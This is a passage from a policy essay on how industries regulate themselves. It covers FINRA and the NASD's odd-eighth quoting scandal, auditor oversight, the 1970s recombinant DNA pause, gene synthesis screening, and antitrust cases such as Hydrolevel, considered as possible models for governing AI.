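Governments can also limit a gatekeeper's discretion, but this may weaken its enforcement. A 2024 European Union regulation requires browsers to recognise certificates from authorities that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that a government could misuse such an authority to spy on web traffic, as DigiNotar's attackers did. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns, provided they notify regulators.

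The harder problem is that nobody can make a gatekeeper enforce a rule that doesn't suit it. Mayer argued in AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track* that browsers' technical tools had shifted leverage in the tracking dispute from advertisers to consumers. He was partly right, since a browser can't detect what a website does with data it has already collected, but it can block many of the cookies (small files stored on the user's computer) that advertisers use to follow people between sites. Apple and Mozilla now do this by default. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in 2020 that Chrome would phase these cookies out, but dropped the plan after repeated delays.

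## Enforcement powers granted by law: the securities industry

Federal law gives the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, both the power to punish its members and a duty to use that power. FINRA can fine brokers or put them out of business, but it has less freedom than a browser maker to choose which rules to enforce. Its predecessor had similar powers, but for years it took no action while the dealers who dominated its committees kept investors' trading costs artificially high.

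### How membership became compulsory

In the 1930s many US dealers traded shares "over the counter", meaning directly with one another rather than on an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, could not easily police them all. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed dealers to form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. Dealers organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year.

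Joining the NASD was voluntary at first, but the Act gave dealers a strong reason to do it. Dealers normally sold shares to one another at a discount, and the NASD could forbid its members to give this discount to non-members. Non-members therefore had to pay the same price as the public, which made it hard to profit from reselling. In 1983 Congress required nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a broker expelled from the NASD had to leave the business.

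The SEC's power over the NASD grew too. Until 1975 the SEC could do little about a negligent self-regulatory organisation (SRO) except write rules of its own or cancel the SRO's registration, which would have left brokers without their regulator. Congress then let the SEC impose milder penalties. The SEC's 1996 report on the NASD lists four cases between 1980 and 1992 in which it used these penalties against other SROs.

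### How FINRA works

In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them. To make a new rule, FINRA consults committees of people from member firms. Its board, which has industry and public members, approves the proposal and sends it to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. A rule has the force of law once the SEC approves it, as Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains.

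FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists operating revenue of $1.66 billion and expenses of $1.72 billion. About 60 percent of the revenue came from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's income and trading volume. Another 23 percent came from charges for services such as registration and qualifying exams, and 17 percent from work for exchanges and other regulators. FINRA had roughly 4,000 employees before it offered them a voluntary buyout in 2025. It planned to spend about 10 percent less in 2026 than it had budgeted for 2025. It can spend fines only on projects such as new technology and investor education, so it doesn't rely on them for daily operations.

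The table shows FINRA's enforcement work in 2025. The number of disciplinary actions and the total fines come from an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported.

| FINRA's enforcement in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Routine examinations of firms | 970 |
| Examinations and investigations for a specific cause | More than 6,500 |
| Disciplinary actions | 431 |
| Fines | $75 million |
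| People suspended | 235 |
| People barred | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |

At this rate, FINRA would routinely examine each firm about once every three years on average, though it chooses firms according to risk. If a firm or broker contests a charge, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case. The loser can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

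### The missing odd eighths

The NASD founded the Nasdaq stock market in 1971 and both owned and regulated it. Dealers on Nasdaq, called market makers, quote a bid, at which they will buy a share, and a higher ask, at which they will sell it. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask on the market is the inside spread. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle have narrowed the spread to 12.5 cents.

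*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). If all quotes are in even eighths, the inside spread is at least 25 cents.

Suppose the best prices for a share are a bid of $20.25 and an ask of $20.50. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. If one dealer had offered to sell at the odd eighth, $20.375, the investor would have lost half as much, saving $125, or about 0.6 percent of the investment. Large institutions could sometimes bargain for a better price, but people trading 1,000 shares or fewer usually had to accept the quoted one.

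The SEC later confirmed the pattern with trading data, testimony and thousands of hours of taped telephone calls. By convention, dealers quoted only even eighths when their own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart. More than 80 percent of the US shares on Nasdaq's main market fitted this convention. Traders who broke it got complaining calls from rivals, and some dealers refused to trade with them. One trader said he had given in to such calls when he was young because "I wanted to be accepted".

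Dealers helped one another in other ways at their customers' expense. In June 1994 a dealer with an order to sell shares in AES Corporation asked a rival to lower its bid from $18.25 to $18. The rival agreed, and the dealer bought 8,000 shares at the lower price, which cost the seller $2,000.

The quoting convention was unwritten and had no formal penalties, but it was binding in practice. Dealers relied on one another for trades, and everyone could immediately see a breach on the screen. Unlike a safety norm, the convention was also profitable for the firms that followed it, so they had good reason to enforce it themselves.

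Some economists doubted that the dealers were colluding. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to the practice of sending orders to a preferred dealer, who matched the best price on the market. A dealer who quoted a better price would therefore attract few extra orders, and had little reason to narrow the spread even if no rivals were pressing to keep it wide.

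This may partly explain the wide spreads, but it doesn't explain the telephone calls. The same dealers also used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public couldn't see. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) examined shares that moved from Nasdaq to another exchange. Trading costs fell sharply for shares that dealers had quoted only in even eighths, but not for the others. Barclay consulted for investors suing the dealers, but the comparison is still good because it follows the same shares from one market to another.

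National newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths on the 27th, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. The paper also found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together. The news coverage may not have been the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting on 24 May to narrow their spreads.

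### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the convention since at least 1990. That June, a member of its trading committee called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that dealers who narrowed spreads could expect telephone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to a New York traders' association, which had published a newsletter the year before telling traders that breaking the convention was unethical.

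In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the pressure on dealers and recommended protecting those who offered better prices. The NASD's top managers received the memo but did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings. The SEC also found a contract with an outside economist that let the NASD pay $1,000 to block publication of unwelcome results.

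The NASD was also lax in enforcing its written rules. Dealers had to trade at the prices they quoted and report each trade within 90 seconds. In most of 1994, at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades were reported late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD investigated a dealer's refusal to trade only if the victim complained in writing. The case could take months, and a victim who won still didn't get the trade.

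The SEC began a formal inquiry in autumn 1994. The table shows how many formal cases the NASD brought under these two rules against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms.

| Year | Cases about refusing to honour quotes | Cases about trade reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
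| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

The jump in 1995 is good evidence that the NASD could have enforced these rules earlier and that government pressure made it act, since dealers probably did not start breaking the rules more often just as the SEC began watching them.

The NASD was much stricter with firms that the dealers disliked. Some firms used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade at prices that dealers had not yet updated. The NASD set up a telephone line for complaints about misuse of the system and carried out special inspections of these firms. Its New York committee sometimes delayed membership applications from firms likely to trade this way, or made them accept restrictions that the NASD's rules did not authorise. Because membership was compulsory, established dealers could use the admissions process to hold back competitors.

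The NASD's structure made this favouritism easy. Staff needed permission from committees of industry members to bring a disciplinary case, and the same committees then judged it. Representatives of dealer firms made up a majority of the most important committees.

The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. A 1963 study of the securities markets had already found over-the-counter dealers failing to honour their quotes and committees of dealers setting wide spreads. Yet the SEC opened its inquiry only after the academic study, several lawsuits and a series of press reports.

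### The reforms of 1996

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to reforms without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation and the Nasdaq market under separate subsidiaries. Industry committees lost their power to block disciplinary cases. Legally trained hearing officers would preside over the cases, although industry members would still make up most of each panel. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff.

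The SEC also changed the trading rules to require dealers to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes, and to stop them from hiding their best prices on private systems such as Instinet. The changes made it harder for dealers to keep spreads wide, even if the NASD's enforcement was weak. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

Some of the old habits seem to have survived. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that after the new trading rules took effect, dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, which suggests that they still feared retaliation from their rivals.

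### The case for and against FINRA

Supporters of self-regulation argue that brokers understand their industry better than civil servants do, can respond faster to new problems, and pay for work that taxpayers would otherwise fund. The SEC repeated most of these arguments in its report condemning the NASD and asked for a better self-regulator rather than a government replacement.

Some evidence supports the claims about expertise and money. FINRA processes an average of about 885 billion market events a day and looks for manipulation across 35 exchanges, which no single firm could do. In 2025 it referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. It is less clear that FINRA's process is quick when someone fights a charge. Eric Smith, the majority owner of a brokerage's parent company, sold bonds on false information in a case covering 2010 to 2015, and a court upheld his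 punishment only in June 2026.

Critics accuse FINRA of leniency. Its disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) traces the decline over the past decade. Total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025* reports that they would have fallen by 15 percent without one unusually large fine. FINRA also gave its members $150 million in rebates in 2025, twice what it fined them.

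The rebates returned some of the extra fees that FINRA had collected because of heavy trading, so they were not a favour to offenders, but they show that fines are a small part of what members pay FINRA. The number of cases could have fallen because behaviour improved or because enforcement weakened.

The two most damaging failures came to light around the 2008 financial crisis. Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage belonged to the NASD and who had once sat on its board, ran a giant Ponzi scheme. FINRA had examined the brokerage but had no authority over the investment advisory business where the fraud occurred. FINRA had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose companies sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that staff had received warnings from at least five sources since 2003.

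These cases don't show that a government agency would have done better. The SEC also missed both frauds for years, and its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff. A second layer of supervision did not catch what the first had missed, as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

FINRA's accountability depends heavily on the SEC, because FINRA investigates, prosecutes and makes the first judgment in its own cases. In 2026 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had given only a "boilerplate" reason for rejecting a broker's petition to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules, according to Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026). A formal right to SEC review does little to hold FINRA accountable if the SEC doesn't engage with the complaint, though one poor explanation doesn't prove that the SEC's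 supervision is weak in general.

### Alpine's challenge in the courts

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has asked the courts whether a private body may hold such powers. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million, told it to stop the misconduct and barred it permanently. Alpine appealed within FINRA and, in October, sued.

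While the appeal was pending, FINRA accused Alpine of violating the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charging over $4 million in improper fees and commissions. In April 2023 it began a fast-track case to expel the firm.

Alpine argues that FINRA has a constitutional problem whether it is public or private. If FINRA is really part of the government, the president must appoint its senior officers, and the firms it prosecutes have constitutional rights against it. If it is private, Congress can't give it government power unless a public agency keeps control. FINRA responds that it is a private body under the SEC's control.

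In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, avoided most of these questions. It held only that FINRA couldn't use its fast-track procedure to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules to comply. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* describes the objection of one judge who wanted to go further, that FINRA investigates, prosecutes and first decides cases without the SEC's control, even if the SEC can reverse the result later. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

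The case returned to a lower court. On 23 April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims, holding that FINRA is private and sufficiently subordinate to the SEC. The eighth claim was that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial. Howell said Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

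The jury question may be the bigger threat to FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that anyone the SEC seeks to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial. Smith, the brokerage owner, tried to use this ruling against FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that he lost because he had not raised the point with the SEC first, but that most of the judges thought he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. The court also held that FINRA could discipline him, though he had never registered with it, because he controlled a member firm. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that another brokerage, Boustead, has since brought a new suit that includes the jury claim.

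FINRA keeps almost all its powers for now, largely because the SEC supervises it. If a proposal to copy FINRA for AI left out the public supervisor, the new private body could still expel members under its own contracts, but Congress would have trouble giving it FINRA's legal powers.

### Why auditors lost the right to inspect one another

Accounting firms that audited US public companies once relied on peer review, in which one firm examined another's quality controls every three years. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report. Unlike the nuclear operators, the auditors did not also face government inspections.

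In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies, set their standards and punish them. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a fee on public companies and brokers, so the audit firms don't control its funding.

This protects the board from the auditors but not from changes at the SEC. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) reports that the SEC removed four of the five members early in 2026. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the large firms that the board inspects. The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 percent, according to CFO Dive.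 PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* gives a planned headcount of 817 by the end of the year, down from 864.

The new board has begun to relax some rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes the board's proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was also planning to close its investor advocate's office.

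In November the board approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, subject to the SEC's approval. The budget would be about 12 percent lower than in 2025. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board plans to find audit failures faster and focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That may be a sensible use of a smaller budget, but auditors could have less reason to fear punishment for careless work that hasn't yet cost investors money.

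## Firms outside the agreement: biotechnology and gene synthesis

A company that makes DNA to order can ignore its industry's safety rules and still find customers, whereas a US stockbroker has to join FINRA to stay in business. Most large DNA suppliers have checked their orders for dangerous material for more than fifteen years. They now want a law requiring every supplier to do so, because those that skip the checks save money and may serve buyers that others turn away. Biotechnology had a similar gap in the 1970s, when academic scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering that did not bind companies.

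### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

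The pause, which campaigners for an AI slowdown often cite, lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits.

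No one is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories had the skills and materials to do so, and Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main tools, asked laboratories that requested it to promise not to use it for the riskiest work. The letter's signatories were leaders of the field, whose good opinion other researchers needed for jobs and grants. Researchers also gave up little, since the pause delayed some experiments by a few months and nobody yet had a product to sell. Its success is therefore weak evidence that companies would give up a profitable product for years.

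In June 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, so an institution that broke them could lose its funding. The guidelines call for research institutions to set up committees to oversee the work (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). Even so, in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other laboratories to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved piece.

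Private companies took no NIH money, so they could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering firms, was founded two months before the guidelines came out. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover everyone, but passed none. Most large companies said they would comply voluntarily, and the NIH later offered to review their plans. The companies' exemption came to matter less as years of experiments produced no sign of harm and the NIH relaxed most of its rules.

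Critics objected that the scientists had settled a public question among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The organisers of Asilomar had also limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This probably made it easier to agree in four days, but it meant that the rules did little about deliberate misuse, which became the main concern once anyone could order DNA by post.

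### How DNA suppliers began to screen

Gene synthesis makes physical DNA from a sequence of letters in a computer file. A researcher sends the file to a supplier and receives the DNA in the post, often to develop a medicine or vaccine. In 2002 scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from DNA made this way. Four years later a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

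That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on security practices. According to Epstein and colleagues, they also wanted to lobby for sensible regulation. In 2004 Congress had passed a law against making smallpox, worded so broadly that suppliers feared breaking it by accident. The consortium worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

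In 2009 the industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of German suppliers was finishing a code that required a human expert to examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more dangerous sequences. Critics pointed out that many suppliers already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months.

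In November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol much like the German code. The episode shows that competition can weaken a safety norm even before anyone signs it, and that public criticism can stop this, at least when the better practice is already common.

### What IGSC members promise

Members compare every order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a possible match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, ask the customer for more information or refuse it. Members also check who their customers are, and supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. Members keep the records for at least eight years. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that these rules closely resemble the US government's voluntary guidance.

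A supplier must show that it can screen orders before it may join the IGSC. But *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the US research consortium EBRC, reports that the IGSC does not require members to be tested again. A member could let its screening decline without anyone noticing, since customers with ordinary orders would see no difference. Epstein and colleagues describe interviews with 18 companies, which varied widely in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it.

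In 2024, an IGSC working group proposed a common set of test sequences and became a separate body. By June 2026 it had published neither tests nor standards. One scientific difficulty is that experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous enough to flag, especially when nobody knows what a gene does.

### Why suppliers gain by staying out

The founding statement, IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, invited every company with significant business in gene synthesis to join. The trade magazine GEN reported at the time that the five founders made 80 percent of all synthesised genes, although there were 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies worldwide. The IGSC had 23 members by 2022, and slides from Twist Bioscience, one of the largest suppliers, later put membership above 40.

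The claimed share has hardly changed. In an announcement published by SynBioBeta (2018), the IGSC still claimed about 80 percent of world capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, uses the same figure to infer that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This is a rough guess, because market share is not the same as share of orders and some non-members screen voluntarily. People may also simply be repeating the 80 percent figure, since it hardly changed while membership grew eightfold.

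Suppliers told the US government in 2020 that screening had risen markedly as a share of their total costs, because they need expensive experts to investigate possible matches while the price of DNA keeps falling. If checking an average order costs $5, that is 1 percent of a $500 order but 10 percent of a $50 one. A supplier that skips the check can charge less, deliver sooner and avoid asking customers awkward questions about confidential research.

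A supplier would bear only a small part of the harm if someone misused DNA it sold. The victims could be anywhere, and the public would probably blame the whole industry. Suppliers have some reason to be careful, because US law restricts who may receive certain sequences and they can be liable for shipping them to the wrong person. But a company that expects never to receive a dangerous order may not think it worth spending money to avoid that liability.

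Non-members also do more damage to this agreement than to most. A safety valve at one chemical plant prevents some accidents even if the plant next door does nothing, but a customer refused by one DNA supplier can try another. If the customer finds a supplier that doesn't check, the refusals have achieved only a delay and perhaps a report to the police. A consortium that covers four-fifths of the market may therefore provide much less than four-fifths of the protection that full coverage would.

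The remaining protection depends partly on wrongdoers not knowing which suppliers to try. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and it to remain hard to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. That last goal rules out public shaming, one of the few punishments available to a voluntary body such as the IGSC, because naming a supplier that doesn't screen would also tell wrongdoers where to order.

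### The supplier test of 2024

In 2024, researchers at MIT ordered DNA related to a controlled pathogen from 38 suppliers, and 36 were willing to provide it. Epstein and colleagues count twelve of the 38 as IGSC members. Even if both suppliers that did not fill the order were members, ten of the twelve members were willing to supply the DNA, so members can't have done much better than non-members.

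The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the DNA and the customer correctly. The objection is reasonable in part, because the test doesn't show what an unknown buyer would have received. But if members followed the protocol and still filled the orders, then either the orders were harmless when placed by those laboratories or the protocol was too weak, and the IGSC had no independent test to determine which.

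The industry has responded better to a different weakness. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two large suppliers reported that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that some screening software missed. The team helped develop a software update, after which the screening caught all but 3 percent. Suppliers have little reason to resist an update to software they already run, so members' willingness to adopt this one is weak evidence of how suppliers that run no such software would act.

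### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

A US government advisory board recommended in 2006 that screening standards be compulsory and that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. They published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch and the final version in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the first such guidance from any national government. Some in the industry complained that the guidance recommended less than suppliers were already doing.

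A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers followed the guidance. It also noted that federal grant-holders made up a large share of US customers, so a rule about where they could buy would give suppliers a strong reason to comply. *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from NSCEB, a commission set up by Congress, warned that voluntary guidance might not be enough.

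In 2024, the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they were screening orders. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, it tied safety rules to federal research funding. But it relied on suppliers' own declarations, and the agencies that were supposed to develop ways to test the suppliers had not done so by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework.

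The first requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and to plan for extending screening to research that receives no federal money. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who disagreed about whether even the older voluntary guidance still applied.

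The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, is much stricter. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and verify screening systems against them, so suppliers no longer just vouch for themselves. Health officials will publish a list of approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST will also try to get dangerous orders past the screening. This tests whether the screening works, whereas the chemical industry's auditors mostly checked that a company had procedures.

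A researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchases. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and a later president could change it. NIST's work also depends on funding.

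Like the guidelines of 1976, the policy does not cover companies, laboratories and individuals that receive no federal money, so they can buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with no federally funded customers loses nothing by staying off the list.

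Two bills in Congress would close this gap. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) supports the Senate version, which would cover every supplier that sells to US customers. The Senate bill would impose fines of up to $500,000 on individuals and $750,000 on companies (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*). The European Union is considering a law with larger penalties, while Britain has so far relied on guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the approaches.

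| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Introduced January 2026, not passed | All suppliers selling to US customers |
| UK screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
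| EU Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |

The EU's maximum fine would be 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $5 million for a supplier with sales of $100 million.

National rules can also affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a supplier abroad may screen to keep those customers. China has no national screening policy, but two of its largest suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, already belong to the IGSC. A supplier that doesn't sell to the United States or Europe would lack this incentive.

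### Why the firms that screen want a law

In June 2026 an open letter called on Congress to require screening and record-keeping. FAI, one of the organisers, lists the signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the chair of the IGSC's board, and executives of US companies that make synthetic DNA, among them Twist, Ansa and ATUM. In 2009 ATUM, then called DNA2.0, was one of the two firms behind the cheaper standard.

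A law requiring screening would remove the price advantage of suppliers that don't screen. NTI notes that the government acknowledges in its own policy that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards. If every supplier has to pay for screening, they can all pass the cost on to customers. A common rule might also help a careful supplier defend itself in court if someone misused DNA it had sold, because the supplier could show that it had followed the law.

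The suppliers already screen, so a law would require little change from them and far more from their competitors. This makes their support believable, but it doesn't show that they would accept a rule that stopped them from selling a profitable product. They also want a single national rule. The letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* warns against a patchwork of conflicting laws. A Maryland technology association raised the same objection in 2021 to a state screening bill, which its sponsors later withdrew.

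Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed law could also protect large suppliers from new competitors, because small companies would find compliance harder to afford. AEI argues instead that uniform standards support innovation and make regulatory capture harder. Much depends on what compliance costs a small company. Free screening software already exists, including SecureDNA, which began at MIT, and a tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. But a small supplier still has to pay someone qualified to investigate the orders that the software flags.

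## Capture by members and the limits set by antitrust law

Compulsory screening would help the DNA suppliers that want it, but it would probably also protect the public. Members of other consortia have used shared rules to shut out a rival, to profit at their customers' expense or to delay stricter laws. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, punishes some of this conduct. It also limits what AI developers can promise one another for the sake of safety.

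### The letter that shut out a boiler device

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore required in its boiler safety code a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. Most US states had adopted the code into law. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s a small firm called Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, a gas utility in Brooklyn.

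John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped the company draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off could include a time delay. An ASME official passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. ASME's procedures let him do this without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, as long as the reply was "unofficial".

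The reply, on ASME's letterhead and signed by the official, warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code, although a device with a delay could comply if the installer placed it high enough. Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in 1972 and complained to ASME. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee, and he helped word the response. The response acknowledged that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers remained wary.

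Hydrolevel sued in 1975. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME did not settle, and argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable because James and Hardin had acted with authority that ASME appeared to have given them. The Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to stop volunteers from abusing its reputation, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so.

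Two people were able to shut Hydrolevel out because they controlled how an existing rule was interpreted, so they didn't need to change a rule or win a vote. Customers had no way of knowing who the two were.

### A vote won by four

The steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) had to win a vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law with few changes. Around 1980 the code approved steel tubing for wiring in buildings but not plastic tubing, which was cheaper to install. Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, proposed adding it to the 1981 edition. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the final decision went to a simple majority vote at the annual meeting.

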